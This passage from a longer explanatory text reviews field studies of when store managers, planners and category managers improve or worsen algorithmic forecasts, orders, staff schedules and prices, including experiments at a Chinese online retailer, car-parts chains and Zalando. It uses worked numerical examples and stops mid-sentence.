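In those records, planners chose which forecasts to change. Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, instead randomly assigned products to different degrees of human involvement. They worked with a consumer-goods supplier with annual revenue of more than $70 billion, and with one of its main customers, one of the largest online retailers in China. The retailer sent the supplier its own forecast for the next 13 weeks. The supplier's system used a neural network and ARIMA, a standard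 statistical method that projects a series from its own past, to combine this with an internal national forecast. The 50-week experiment ended in April 2020.

The system worked in six steps. It matched the two companies' product codes, estimated the retailer's share of national demand, converted the national forecast into one for the retailer, weighed that against the retailer's own forecast, assembled a 13-week forecast, and released it after a review. Revilla and colleagues divided 1,888 SKUs into three groups:

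- For 873, the algorithm produced the forecast and nobody intervened ("automation").
- For 746, planners could intervene in the second and fourth steps ("adjustable automation"), for example to allow for a promotion or a stock shortage.
- For 269, planners took part in all six steps ("augmentation").

The 15 planners each had more than four years' experience in e-commerce forecasting. The second group is also augmentation in the more usual sense of the word. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much involvement helps than of whether people should be involved at all.

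Revilla and colleagues measured uncertainty by a product's age. They classed products launched less than six months earlier, about a quarter of the total, as highly uncertain because these had little sales history. The table gives the estimated average error for each group, and lower figures are better.

| Products | Forecast horizon | Algorithm alone | People at two steps | People at all six steps |
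|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 2 weeks | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| Established | 2 weeks | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| New | 13 weeks | 1.05 | 0.92 | 2.23 |
| Established | 13 weeks | 1.59 | 1.35 | 0.78 |

People helped most with established products over a 13-week horizon, where involving them at all six steps halved the error. They did worst with new products over two weeks, where involving them at every step more than doubled the error. For established products over two weeks, the best design involved people at only two steps and cut the error by 39 per cent, while involving them at all six did no better than the algorithm alone. For new products, the differences between the algorithm alone and people at two steps were too small to be reliable at either horizon.

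Revilla and colleagues attribute the pattern to what planners can see in the data. Over short periods, planners mistake random movements for signals. Over longer ones, they pay more attention to a product's usual level of sales and can draw on what they know about how products' sales grow and decline. A long sales history also makes unusual events easier to notice.

The 13-week figures are probably ratios of forecast to actual demand, so 1.00 is perfect and lower isn't always better. Ye Ma, one of the researchers, defines the measure this way in an earlier thesis on the same project, *Human-Machine Teaming for Intelligent Demand Planning* (2020). If the later figures are the same ratio, the algorithm alone forecast 59 per cent too much for established products, and involving planners at every step changed this to 22 per cent too little. For new products, the algorithm alone forecast only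 5 per cent too much, but with planners at every step the forecasts were more than twice what sold, which looks like the optimism at the British manufacturers. The main finding still holds, since involving planners at every step is still best for established products and worst for new ones. But an average ratio measures bias, not accuracy, because a forecast of half of demand and another of one and a half times demand average to a perfect 1.00.

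### What the random assignment and the matching can support

The experiment supports causal conclusions mainly because it used random assignment. Revilla and colleagues then adjusted for differences in price, speed of sale, product category and the retailer's own ranking of products. They estimated how likely a product with given characteristics was to end up in each group, and gave more weight to products of a kind that was rare in their group. They combined these weights with a regression that predicts forecast error, so the result is correct if either of the two models is correct.

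Matching of this kind can't correct for something nobody recorded, such as a launch campaign. It would be fairly weak evidence without random assignment, but with it, matching mostly removes differences that arose by chance. The third group is the doubtful part, because the researchers capped its size when working on all six steps took planners so long. The cap does no harm if it only meant a smaller random draw, but if anyone chose which products to leave out, the comparisons with the largest effects are the least reliable. That group also probably had only about 70 new products.

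The sample may contain fewer distinct products than it appears to. Ma's thesis also has groups of exactly 873 and 746, but it counts each product at each distribution centre as a separate record. The 1,888 may therefore include the same product at several distribution centres. Errors for those records could rise and fall together, which would make the results less certain than the published margins suggest.

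The timing matters even more. The analysis uses the 13-week measure from the final week, which covers roughly January to April 2020, when COVID-19 was disrupting shopping across China. An algorithm trained on the previous months had no data on such conditions, but the planners were living through them, so their advantage on established products may have been unusually large that spring.

Ma's thesis also includes products that planners forecast by hand. The algorithm alone cut the two-week error for these products by 60 per cent, but the comparison doesn't only reflect the difference between people and AI, because the manual process left out the retailer's forecast, which was too much data to handle by hand. Across all products, the thesis found no significant difference in the 13-week measure between the three groups that used the algorithm. A firm that looked only at that average would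 have missed that human involvement helped with some products and hurt with others.

### Do new products need more human judgment or less?

*Human in the Loop* (Choi, Forker and colleagues, 2022) studied an American car-parts retailer and seems to reach the opposite conclusion about new products. The retailer sells nearly half a million different parts, but an average store has room for about 25,000. A model predicts which parts will sell in each store, and a handful of managers can override its recommendations. The managers' judgment was most valuable for parts with volatile demand or little sales history.

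That doesn't mean the overrides helped overall. *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* (Choi and co-authors, FM magazine) reports that managers overrode 48 per cent of recommendations in one product category, and that 38 per cent of all decisions were overrides they probably shouldn't have made. So only about one override in five was justified. Managers and the model together made the right decision 53 per cent of the time. If each unjustified override replaced a sound recommendation, the model alone would have been right about 80 per cent of the time. Managers were also only slightly more likely to override the model where their judgment was most useful. The odds of an override were 10 per cent higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one, and about 6 per cent higher for a part with volatile demand.

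Pressure from store owners made the overrides worse. Some stores belong to the company and others to independent owners, who worry more about cash and tend to see the model as a way of selling them more stock. Managers intervened equally often in both, but 37 per cent of their overrides for independent stores were downward, against 7 per cent for company stores. As a result, independent stores often went without parts that would probably have sold. In the British companies downward changes were more reliable, so a firm deciding whether to trust an override needs to know who wanted the change as well as its direction. AICPA & CIMA's *Predictive Analytics* (2023), a summary from the accountancy bodies behind the research, adds that analysts who specialised in choosing stock made worse decisions than generalists.

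The two studies use "uncertainty" differently. Revilla and colleagues use it to mean that a product is new. Choi and colleagues use it to mean volatile demand, which the Chinese experiment did not measure, and they treat a short sales history separately. So the studies don't conflict over volatile products, but they seem to disagree about new ones.

Several differences between the studies could explain this. Choi's managers judged whether a part would sell in a particular store at all, whereas the Chinese planners had to predict how many units would sell each week, which is harder for a product with no history. The managers also chose when to intervene. The planners in the third group worked on every step whether or not they knew anything useful, and each extra step gave them another chance to add optimism. The Chinese algorithm also had more information about new products than sales history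 alone would provide, because it received the retailer's own forecast and promotion schedule. The Chinese study gives stronger evidence of cause and effect because it was an experiment, whereas Choi and colleagues relied on company records of what managers had chosen to do. The two results are consistent if people can improve a new product's forecast when they know something specific about the product, but make it worse when a procedure requires their input regardless.

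Fildes and colleagues found that people's changes to forecasts helped more when demand was steadier. Their measure of volatility, the standard deviation of sales divided by the average, includes both random swings and ones that a well-placed person can foresee. If sales jump whenever a nearby rival runs a promotion, an algorithm without data on those promotions can't predict the jumps, but a manager who sees the rival's leaflets can. Volatile demand is therefore a reason to involve a manager only where she has information the algorithm lacks.

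### Evidence from 2025

When planners have information the algorithm lacks, they seem to use it less often than firms hope. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and analysed them in the same way. Planners' changes improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of SKUs. Downward changes usually helped, especially large ones, while upward changes were more likely to do harm. There was only weak evidence that planners made good use of the extra information. They seemed instead to respond to cues that were irrelevant or of little use for predicting demand.

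Correcting for the planners' usual bias did improve the adjusted forecasts. This can work because planners' changes can contain useful information even when they are the wrong size. If planners raise forecasts by 50 units on average and demand turns out only 20 higher, less than half that amount, the adjustments make the forecasts worse, but a firm that applied two fifths of each one would be right on average. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* (Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen, 2023) compared several ways of combining planners' judgment with the algorithm's forecast and found that the choice matters a great deal.

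People can also add profit by changing forecasts. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a field experiment at a car-parts chain. Merchants could change the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm, which still calculated the stock. Profit was 4.92 per cent higher on average than when the algorithm ran without their changes. The experiment covered 17,476 SKUs and 24 merchants. Kesavan and colleagues classed only 521 of the SKUs as growing, so the average mostly reflects established products, the kind on which the Chinese planners also did best.

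Kesavan and colleagues also measured accuracy, and confirmed that a more accurate forecast does not necessarily lead to higher profit. Suppose the newsvendor store, where a unit short costs 4 and a unit left over costs 2, orders exactly what the planner forecasts. A forecast 10 units too high then costs 20, while one 10 units too low costs 40. A planner who often guesses slightly high could therefore earn the store more than a planner with smaller errors who often guesses low.

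## When should managers be able to change what the algorithm orders, stocks or schedules?

The car-parts merchants who raised profit by 4.92 per cent changed only the forecast, and the algorithm still worked out the stock. Many managers can go further and change the order itself, the day it arrives, the range of products a store carries or the staff rota. To choose any of these, an algorithm needs a forecast, an objective (usually keeping total cost low) and constraints, such as shelf size or the hours an employee can work. A manager can improve the result only if one of these is wrong or incomplete, or if the algorithm fails to find the best answer. A firm deciding how much discretion to allow therefore has to find out what its managers are correcting.

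### Handling work, shelf space and blame

Ordering systems usually weigh the cost of holding stock against the cost of running out. A store manager also has to get each delivery onto the shelves. Suppose her staff can shelve 600 cases a day in normal hours, and Wednesday's delivery brings 400 cases and Friday's brings 700. If staff shelve 50 cases an hour, moving 100 cases from Friday to Wednesday saves two hours of overtime, and the store holds those cases for two more days. This is worthwhile for tinned tomatoes, but an algorithm that counts only stock costs would treat it as a loss.

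Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010) found in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* that supermarket managers consistently moved orders advised by an automated system from peak days to earlier, quieter ones. The study covered orders, shipments and till sales for 19,417 product-store combinations in five stores of one chain. How often managers moved orders depended on case size relative to average demand, spare shelf space, product variety, uncertainty in demand, and errors in the system's seasonal pattern.

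These factors make sense given how stores work. A case that lasts three weeks can arrive on almost any day, but a product that sells a case a day needs a daily delivery. Staff have to handle a case twice if it doesn't fit on the shelf, because it goes to the back room first. Van Donselaar and colleagues concluded that managers were improving on the system by accounting for handling work and the extra sales from fuller shelves, which it ignored. They inferred this from which products' orders managers changed, and did not measure how much profit the changes earned.

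They then built a method that learns from managers' past changes and adjusts the system's advice as the managers did. It spread the handling work more evenly than the managers had, while keeping about the same number of days' stock. The managers knew something valuable, but once the algorithm took that knowledge into account, the chain didn't need them to keep correcting orders by hand. Alibaba later took a similar approach to warehouse packing.

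Managers may also depart from the advice because their incentives differ from the firm's, as van Donselaar and colleagues point out. If head office complains about every empty shelf but rarely about leftovers, the manager of the newsvendor store may act as though a unit short costs 8 instead of 4. Her critical fractile is then 8 / (8 + 2) = 0.8 instead of two thirds, and she orders 117 instead of 109. Expected profit falls from 356 to 353. The loss on one order is small, but she will repeat it on every order for every product.

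The firm should want changes that save handling work and discourage those that protect the manager from blame. It can't tell them apart by the size of a single order, since either motive can lead to a larger one. The pattern across days can help, because a manager who is smoothing deliveries orders more on quiet days and less on busy ones, while one who fears blame orders more on both.

### Twenty convenience stores and a moving average

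Small chains often can't afford an elaborate forecasting system, so their managers have more to correct. In *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*, Li, Wang and Xu (2025) tested a basic system with a convenience-store chain in mainland China. The system forecast demand from a moving average of past sales and recommended when and how much to reorder, and managers could change both recommendations. The chain introduced it in some stores but not in others. According to Chong's *Digitally-assisted empowerment*, published by Singapore Management University, the test covered about 20 stores for more than six months in 2019. Each store stocked about 1,000 items and had sales of just under 3,000 yuan a day.

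The stores with the system improved their service levels (how reliably they had products in stock) by 2.9 per cent without holding more inventory, and sales and revenue did not fall. They did it by reordering earlier and in smaller quantities. Suppose a store sells 10 bottles of a drink while it waits for a delivery. If it orders 24 bottles when its stock falls to 12, it has about 2 left when the delivery arrives, and its average stock is about 2 + 24/2 = 14. If it orders 16 bottles when its stock falls to 16, it has about 6 left and its average stock is still about 6 + 16/2 = 14. The stock left to cover a busy day triples, but the store has to order 50 per cent more often.

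Although managers ordered more often, their daily ordering time fell by 36.5 per cent, from 72 minutes to about 45, because the system filled in the quantities. Most managers also stopped ordering on the shop floor, where customers had interrupted them, and placed orders from home or while commuting. Xu told Chong that he had expected managers to resent the system because it might replace them, but they liked it.

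Managers still changed many recommendations. For popular items, they often ordered before the system told them to, or ordered more than it recommended. They told Li and colleagues they were anticipating increases in demand that the system had not yet detected. In a heatwave, for example, managers ordered more drinks, and stores in business districts had to allow for companies buying snacks in bulk for events.

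A moving average will miss such increases at first. If a drink sold 20, 24, 28 and 32 bottles in the last four weeks, the four-week average is 26, but the store will sell 36 next week if the trend continues. When sales grow by g units a week, an average of the last k weeks falls short of next week's sales by g(k + 1)/2 units, which is 10 here. A manager who has read the weather forecast can do better than the average without any special skill at forecasting.

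For slow-moving items, managers more often postponed the order because they worried about being left with too much stock. They may have been right to worry, because if a product sells about one unit a week, one extra sale in a four-week window raises the forecast by a quarter, and the system can then recommend ordering a case on very little evidence. Li and colleagues conclude that the recommendations need to become more accurate for slow sellers as well as top sellers.

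*The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, an earlier abstract about the experiment that Xu wrote for a talk, gives a less favourable picture of the same behaviour. Xu reported that managers constantly postponed orders the system recommended, rushed to order when it recommended nothing, and inflated the quantities. They complied least when the algorithm was most precise, and most when it was least precise and their own judgment would have been most valuable. Xu called this the "compliance trap". The likely cause is that managers rely on the system when demand is erratic and the task feels hard, and trust themselves when it feels easy, but products that are easy for a manager to forecast are usually easy for the algorithm too.

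Both accounts can be true, since a manager can be right about a heatwave and still add needless units of something that sells steadily. But the experiment can't show which effect was larger, because it compared stores where managers ordered with the system's help to stores where they ordered without it, and no store sent the system's orders straight to the supplier. The gains in service and time are therefore good evidence for introducing such a system, but the evidence for letting managers override it comes from interviews and the pattern of their changes.

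### Car parts at different stages of their life

To find out what overrides are worth, a firm has to compare them with the algorithm's own decisions. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) did this at a car-parts retailer. The merchants, who manage its product lines, could overrule a data-driven tool on which SKUs to remove. An experiment is especially useful for this kind of decision because, when a merchant keeps a part that the tool would have dropped, the firm otherwise never learns whether customers would have bought a similar part instead.

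On average, the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent. Merchants did better than the tool on products in the growth stage of their life cycle, but worse on mature and declining ones.

The most natural explanation is that sales history is least informative for new products. A part that has sold twice in its first three months looks like a slow seller, but a merchant may know that it fits a popular car model that will soon start needing repairs, which the sales record would not show. For a mature part, the record contains most of what matters, and a merchant who reacts to recent sales is mostly reacting to chance. Suppose a part sells 26 units a week on average, with a standard deviation of 5. Forecasting next week's sales from the average of the last four weeks gives a typical error of about 5.6 units, compared with 7.1 when using last week's sales alone. Averaging is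 the better method here, although it did badly on the growing drink.

A lagging forecast can't be the whole explanation, though. A moving average overestimates falling sales by as much as it underestimates rising ones, so merchants should also have had an advantage on declining products, but they did worse. By that stage the tool probably had years of data on the part and on how sales of similar parts had declined, while a merchant who had bought a line for years may have been slow to give up on it.

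The later experiment in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* supports the finding about new products. The gain was largest for SKUs with high margins, SKUs with less historical data, and SKUs from large suppliers, according to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an overview of 39 papers in the journal *Management Science*. Kesavan and colleagues explain the pattern with a framework in which people do well when they have the motivation, opportunity and ability. A merchant plausibly has more reason to make an effort when margins are high, and more to add when there is little historical data. Large suppliers may give her better information about planned launches or promotions.

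The merchants could choose when to step in, unlike the Chinese planners who did worst with new products. A firm that wants to use people's knowledge of new products should therefore invite them to make changes rather than require it.

It is harder to say why overrides lost money in one car-parts experiment and made money in the other. One possible reason is that the merchants intervened at different points. Merchants who change a forecast only have to be right about demand, because the algorithm still accounts for the costs, while those who overrule the final decision also have to judge margins, space and what customers would buy instead. But the two experiments also involved different decisions, and neither randomly assigned merchants to change the forecast for some products and the final decision for others. The idea that changing the forecast is safer is plausible but untested in the field.

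Laboratory evidence supports asking managers for forecasts instead of orders. Flicker (2025), whose work the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises, developed a method called FIND that does this. It works out what demand tends to be when a manager gives a particular forecast, which corrects for her biases, and then calculates the best order. Suppose that when the newsvendor store's manager has forecast 130, demand has averaged 120 with a standard deviation of 20. The best order is 120 + 0.43 × 20, or about 129, whatever she would have ordered herself. Across eight experiments, some of which gave participants their private information as images or sounds, FIND did better than the participants' own orders and the algorithms it was compared with. In a store, it would need a long enough record of each manager's forecasts to learn her biases.

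Asking people for a forecast can also make them more willing to follow the algorithm that uses it. Kawaguchi's *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm* reports a field experiment at a drinks vending-machine business, where an algorithm recommended which products to stock. Workers were reluctant to follow its advice, but less so when it used their own forecasts.

### Staff schedules and rules that can bend

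Managers seem to do better when they change staff schedules. Large retailers mostly use workforce management systems, which forecast how busy each hour will be and assign shifts within limits such as labour law and the hours each employee can work. Store managers often change these schedules. Kwon, Raman and Tamayo first described this work in December 2022, and Kwon's *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores* (2024) examines how managers can raise productivity by overriding such a system. *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* cites Kwon and colleagues' studies from 2024 and 2025 as evidence that managers' changes are associated with higher labour productivity.

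Part of the explanation is similar to the one for new products. Managers use their knowledge of local conditions and of each employee's strengths, which matters most for newly hired workers. The system has no record of a new cashier, just as it has no sales history for a new part, but a manager who has watched her for two shifts knows whether she can run a till alone on a Saturday.

The other part, which has no equivalent in the ordering studies, is that managers know which constraints are hard and which are soft. A hard constraint is one the store can't break, such as a legal limit on how late a 16-year-old may work. A soft one is a preference, or a record that may be out of date. Many final schedules break the availability limits recorded in the system. Suppose a store needs four people on Saturday morning but the system lists only three as available, so it leaves the shift one person short.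 A manager who remembers that Ana blocked out Saturdays for a course that ended in June can call her and fill the shift.

Relaxing a constraint gives the manager options that the algorithm could not consider. The best schedule from this larger set is always at least as good as the best from the original set, so a manager who knows that a rule can be relaxed can find a better schedule than even a perfect optimiser. She still has to be right about the rule, and Ana has to agree.

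The evidence that these changes help is correlational, so it is weaker than the evidence from the car-parts experiments. Good managers may both edit schedules more and run better stores for other reasons. Managers may also have time to improve the schedule only when the store is already running smoothly. To test whether the changes themselves help, a retailer could randomly choose weeks in which a store's manager may change the algorithm's schedule only to comply with the law or cover absences, and compare them with weeks in which the manager can edit freely.

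Productivity also leaves out some of the harm a schedule can do. In a study in Kwon's dissertation, Kwon and Raman examine how inconsistent schedules can increase lateness and absence. They argue that such schedules may help managers match staff to demand but harm employees' performance and well-being. A manager who keeps calling the most obliging employee at short notice could raise productivity for a month but later lose that employee. Another chapter of the dissertation examines Fair Workweek laws, which limit how freely stores can change shifts. Where such laws apply, limits on shift changes that used to be soft constraints become hard ones.

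Scheduling systems are also gaining some of the information that gave managers their advantage. Many now forecast demand with machine learning, and newer tools can estimate from past attendance who is likely to be late or absent. Employees may be able to enter their preferences in ordinary language, so Ana could tell the system herself that her course has ended. Managers' changes will probably add less as systems get better information, which the systems studied so far often lacked.

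When people disagree about what a schedule should achieve, a firm can also let them choose among good schedules instead of editing one. San Francisco's school district did this when it redesigned its start times, which affect bus costs, parents and teachers. Lian and colleagues built a tool that let policymakers explore thousands of near-optimal schedules and see the consequences of each (Lian et al., 2025; summarised in the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*). The district saves $5 million a year with the schedule it chose. Every option was close to the best on the goals in the model, so officials could consider other goals without giving up much on those.

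### Deciding which changes to allow

A firm can learn a lot by asking managers why they changed a recommendation, since different reasons call for different responses.

| Why the manager changes the result | What is wrong | What the firm can do |
|---|---|---|
| Friday's delivery is too big to shelve | The objective omits handling work | Add handling costs to the algorithm |
| Head office blames her for empty shelves | Her incentives differ from the firm's | Judge her on leftovers as well as shortages |
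| A heatwave or an office party is coming | The forecast lacks the news | Let her enter it or raise the order |
| A new product is about to take off | The sales history is too short | Let merchants change the forecast |
| An employee's recorded hours are out of date | A constraint is wrong | Let her agree the shift, then correct the record |
| A steady seller "looks low" | Probably nothing | Keep the algorithm's order |

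Discretion is most useful for news that arrives irregularly, such as a heatwave. If managers make the same correction every week, such as moving Friday's cases, the firm should build it into the algorithm, as van Donselaar and colleagues did. Managers then have more time to respond to irregular news, and the firm no longer depends on them to remember the correction.

The value of discretion also changes over time, as a growing product matures or the system builds up a few months of records on how a new cashier works. A firm could therefore let merchants overrule the algorithm on a part until it has, say, a year of sales, and after that only for a specific reason. Most firms instead tie the power to override to a job title, so the same merchant can overrule the algorithm on a part launched last month and on one that has sold steadily for ten years.

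To set such a limit, the firm needs to record the algorithm's original figure, the manager's figure and her reason for the change. For most orders, it can compare the two figures once it knows the sales, but it can't do this for a part it stopped stocking or a shift it never ran. For stocking and shift decisions, it could accept managers' changes in a randomly chosen half of the cases and keep the algorithm's decision in the rest, which would show whether the changes improve results.

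## When should managers be able to override an algorithm's prices?

Many retailers now let an algorithm set prices and allow managers to change those they disagree with. Sales records can't show how much of a product would have sold at another price, so a firm has to block some of these overrides at random to learn what they are worth. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of two such experiments at Zalando, one of Europe's largest online fashion retailers.

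### How Zalando sets a discount

Every product at Zalando starts at full price. Later, the pricing system begins to revise its discount each week, between 0 and 70 per cent. A forecasting model predicts how many units the product would sell in each country at 15 different discount levels. An optimiser then picks the discount for each product in each country to maximise profit while meeting a revenue target. It must also stay within safety limits, such as a maximum change from one week to the next, because forecasts are least reliable for prices far from those the firm has already tried.

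Category managers each look after one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear. They see the algorithm's prices and can propose deeper discounts, but they can't raise a price. They usually propose discounts once a week, for products where they think they can beat the algorithm, and each discount is the same for every country. Pricing managers then approve or reject the proposals country by country, in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check only whether the overall level of discounts is acceptable, so nobody reviews individual cuts. Overrides made up about 7 per cent of daily prices, and the products concerned brought in about 15 per cent of revenue but only 7 per cent of profit.

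Managers follow fashion closely and may notice that a style is fading before it shows in the sales data. They also cut prices to clear stock when the firm has bought too much. But an average category has about 39,000 products, so managers have little time to think about any one of them, let alone how demand for it differs between countries.

### What a price cut has to earn

Suppose a jacket costs Zalando 30 euros. Cutting its price from 50 to 40 halves the profit on each one, from 20 to 10, so the cut pays only if Zalando sells at least twice as many. In general,

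required sales multiple = (old price − unit cost) / (new price − unit cost) = (50 − 30) / (40 − 30) = 2.

If sales rise from 100 jackets to 160, revenue rises from 5,000 to 6,400 euros but profit falls from 2,000 to 1,600. A manager who watches sales would think the price cut had worked.

A uniform discount makes this worse. Suppose the same price cut raises sales from 100 to 250 in one country and from 100 to 130 in another. Profit rises from 2,000 to 2,500 in the first country but falls from 2,000 to 1,300 in the second, so total profit falls by 200. Cutting the price only in the first country, where shoppers are more price-sensitive, would raise total profit by 500.

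A firm with a demand forecast can make this comparison for every override before it takes effect. Zalando's researchers ranked overrides from worst to best by the predicted difference in profit margin between the algorithm's price and the manager's, a measure the company already used for other purposes.

### Blocking the overrides with the worst predictions

Huelden and colleagues ran a 15-day pilot on the lower-ranked half of the proposed overrides in 12 countries, covering 32,897 products and 124,923 product-country combinations. They grouped similar products into clusters and randomly blocked overrides for whole clusters, because shoppers might respond to a blocked discount by buying a similar item that was still discounted, which would distort the comparison. Category managers did not know about the experiment.

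Preventing the managers from overriding the algorithm with discounts raised prices by about 30 per cent. Unit sales fell by 65 per cent and revenue by 60 per cent, but profit rose by 237 per cent.

When the researchers split the pilot's overrides into a worse-ranked and a better-ranked half, the products in one half were losing money with the managers' discounts in place. If that was the worse half, as seems likely, the pilot's products made an overall loss under the overrides, and the 237 per cent means that a loss of 100 became a profit of about 137. Percentage changes from a small or negative starting figure look dramatic, so the sign of the effect matters more than its size.

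The ranking was informative even among these weak overrides. Blocking the better-ranked half raised profit by 58 per cent less than blocking the worse-ranked half. Prices also varied more between countries without the overrides, as expected if uniform discounts were part of the problem. The managers may also have cut prices too deeply everywhere, and the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

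### Blocking every override

The researchers then tested the whole range of 650,000 products in eight countries. They randomly divided about five million combinations of product and country into groups and blocked every override in one group for 13 days. Managers had proposed and approved discounts for about 7 per cent of the combinations. The table shows how blocking affected those products, alongside the pilot results.

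| Overrides blocked | Price | Unit sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, lower-ranked half only | +30% | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Full range, all overrides | +14% | −39% | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
| Full range, lower-ranked half | +14% | −27% | −21% | +11% (not significant) |
| Full range, higher-ranked half | +14% | −50% | −51% | −32% |

On average, the managers' discounts increased revenue, and blocking them had no clear effect on profit. Given the margin of error, the true effect of blocking could be anything from a fall of about 29 per cent in profit on these products to a rise of about 4 per cent, so overrides as a whole probably did the firm a little good. Comparing the two groups only during the experiment gives a 30 per cent fall in profit, but the products in the blocked group had already been earning about 22 per cent less beforehand, probably by chance.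 The figures in the table correct for this.

The average combines two different results. Blocking the higher-ranked half of overrides clearly lost money, while blocking the lower-ranked half may have made some. Managers had cut prices by about the same amount in both halves, so the size of the discounts doesn't explain the difference. The higher-ranked discounts roughly doubled unit sales, while the lower-ranked ones raised them by a little over a third. By the rule for the jacket, a cut from 100 to 87 that doubles sales raises profit if the product costs less than about 74. If the same cut raises sales by only 37 per cent, the product must cost less than about 52.

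The pilot and the lower-ranked half of the full range cover the same sort of override, but blocking those overrides had very different effects on profit. The pilot's discounts were about twice as deep, and the countries differed. A firm that copied Zalando could reasonably expect the ranking to separate good overrides from bad ones, but it should not expect to gain 237 per cent.

The experiments suggest that a firm should let managers override prices but filter the overrides by predicted margin. It would compare the expected profit at both prices and block an override if its expected profit is much lower than the algorithm's. Zalando's split at the median was convenient for the analysis, but a firm would do better to set its cut-off in money, because most overrides may be good in some weeks and bad in others. It should also apply the filter country by country, so that a uniform discount can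 go ahead in the countries where it pays. Managers in the pilot didn't know that anyone was blocking their discounts. Under a permanent filter, they might propose shallower cuts to get past it or put less effort into proposals they expect it to reject.

### Does a two-week test miss the value of clearing stock?

Both experiments ended after about two weeks, but managers often discount a product to avoid being left with it months later. Suppose Zalando has 200 of the jackets and must sell any left at the end of the season for 20 euros each. At a price of 50 euros, it sells 100 now and 100 at the end of the season, which brings in 5,000 + 2,000 = 7,000 euros. At 40 euros, it sells 160 now and 40 at the end, which brings in 6,400 + 800 = 7,200 euros. The price cut therefore earns 200 euros more over the season, even though it reduced profit by 400 euros over the two weeks.

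The two answers differ because the cost of selling a jacket today is the 20 euros Zalando would get for it later, not the 30 euros it has already paid. With 20 in place of 30, sales have to rise by only half for the price cut to break even, because (50 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 1.5.

The error can also go the other way. If the remaining jackets would all have sold at 50 euros next month, each one sold today at 40 loses 10 euros, and no increase in sales can make up for it. *Setting optimal prices during a sales event steered by humans* (Gouttes, 2024), a presentation about Zalando's algorithm, gives its goal as the highest profit over the whole year, so the algorithm may well be holding some prices up for this reason. A two-week test therefore leaves out some of the benefit of both the managers' discounts and the algorithm's higher prices. To correct for this, a firm could value the stock left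 at the end of the test at the price it later sold for.

Clearance sales at Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, offer a useful check because the pricing algorithm aimed for the highest revenue over the whole sale, which lasted 10 to 12 weeks. The firm had already paid for the stock by then. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied this algorithm, which recommended weekly markdowns to the managers in charge of each country. In a 2008 pilot, it raised clearance revenue by about 6 per cent.

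Managers still often overrode the algorithm. In the autumn–winter 2010 sale, they followed 61 per cent of its recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46 per cent in countries where franchise partners ran them. When they overrode a recommendation, they usually set a lower price. The typical recommendation was to leave the price unchanged, but the typical manager cut it by about 20 per cent. Before the algorithm was introduced, managers had marked down products whose stock looked likely to outlast the sale, and they kept doing so. The more weeks the stock was expected to last, the more likely they were to override the recommendation.

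Selling all the stock doesn't always bring in the most revenue. Suppose a country has 100 shirts left, and 70 of them would sell at 20 euros while all 100 would sell at 12. Selling all 100 brings in 1,200 euros, while selling 70 brings in 1,400, even if the firm throws the other 30 away. Zara's managers earned more when their revenue rose, so their incentives don't explain the difference. The old reports had shown them stock and speed of sales, and the new system still displayed both.

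In 2011 Zara began showing managers the revenue from the sale as a share of what the stock would have fetched at full price. This had no detectable effect. In 2012 it added each manager's own figure from the previous year for comparison, and the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers of Zara's own stores. Zara made each change everywhere at once, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised one.

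Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca didn't measure what individual overrides earned, and some of the managers' markdowns may have been right. But the 2008 pilot measured results over a sale, which include the full value of clearing stock, and the algorithm still did better. So although the value of clearing stock may justify some of Zalando's blocked discounts, managers can also overvalue it.

### Can a forecast recognise what it is missing?

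When a manager has information that is missing from the forecast, a filter built on the same forecast will evaluate her price using the wrong numbers. Suppose a dress costs the retailer 30 euros, and the forecast is that it will sell 100 units at 50 euros and 160 at 40. The manager wants to cut the price from 50 to 40, but the filter blocks the cut because forecast profit falls from 2,000 euros to 1,600. She has noticed, however, that the style is going out of fashion, and the dress would actually sell 60 units at 50 euros and 130 at 40. Her price would have earned 1,300 euros, 100 more than the algorithm's.

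This is puzzling, because if the algorithm has already chosen the best price according to its forecast, no override should score better. Huelden and colleagues think the safety limits explain it. According to the forecast, the best discount on a product might be 45 per cent, while the limit on weekly changes holds it at 30. Managers aren't bound by that limit. If a manager also proposes 45 per cent, the firm has a better reason to exceed the limit than the forecast or her judgment would give it alone. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but it fits the way the ranking works.

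If they are right, the filter identifies overrides that the forecast already supported but misses private information that contradicts the forecast, so it will block some good overrides. A manager with specific news therefore needs a way to add it to the forecast before the filter runs.

Another approach is to decide which cases need a person before anyone sets a price. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2024), in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, studied an American metals retailer that sells aluminium to small industrial firms. It has no price list, and its 17 salespeople quoted a price for each order. For each salesperson, the researchers fitted a regression to her quotes from January 2016 to April 2017. The model predicts the margin she would charge from the order's weight, the cost of the metal, the customer's history and other factors. It applies her own habits more consistently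 than she does, rather than looking for the most profitable price.

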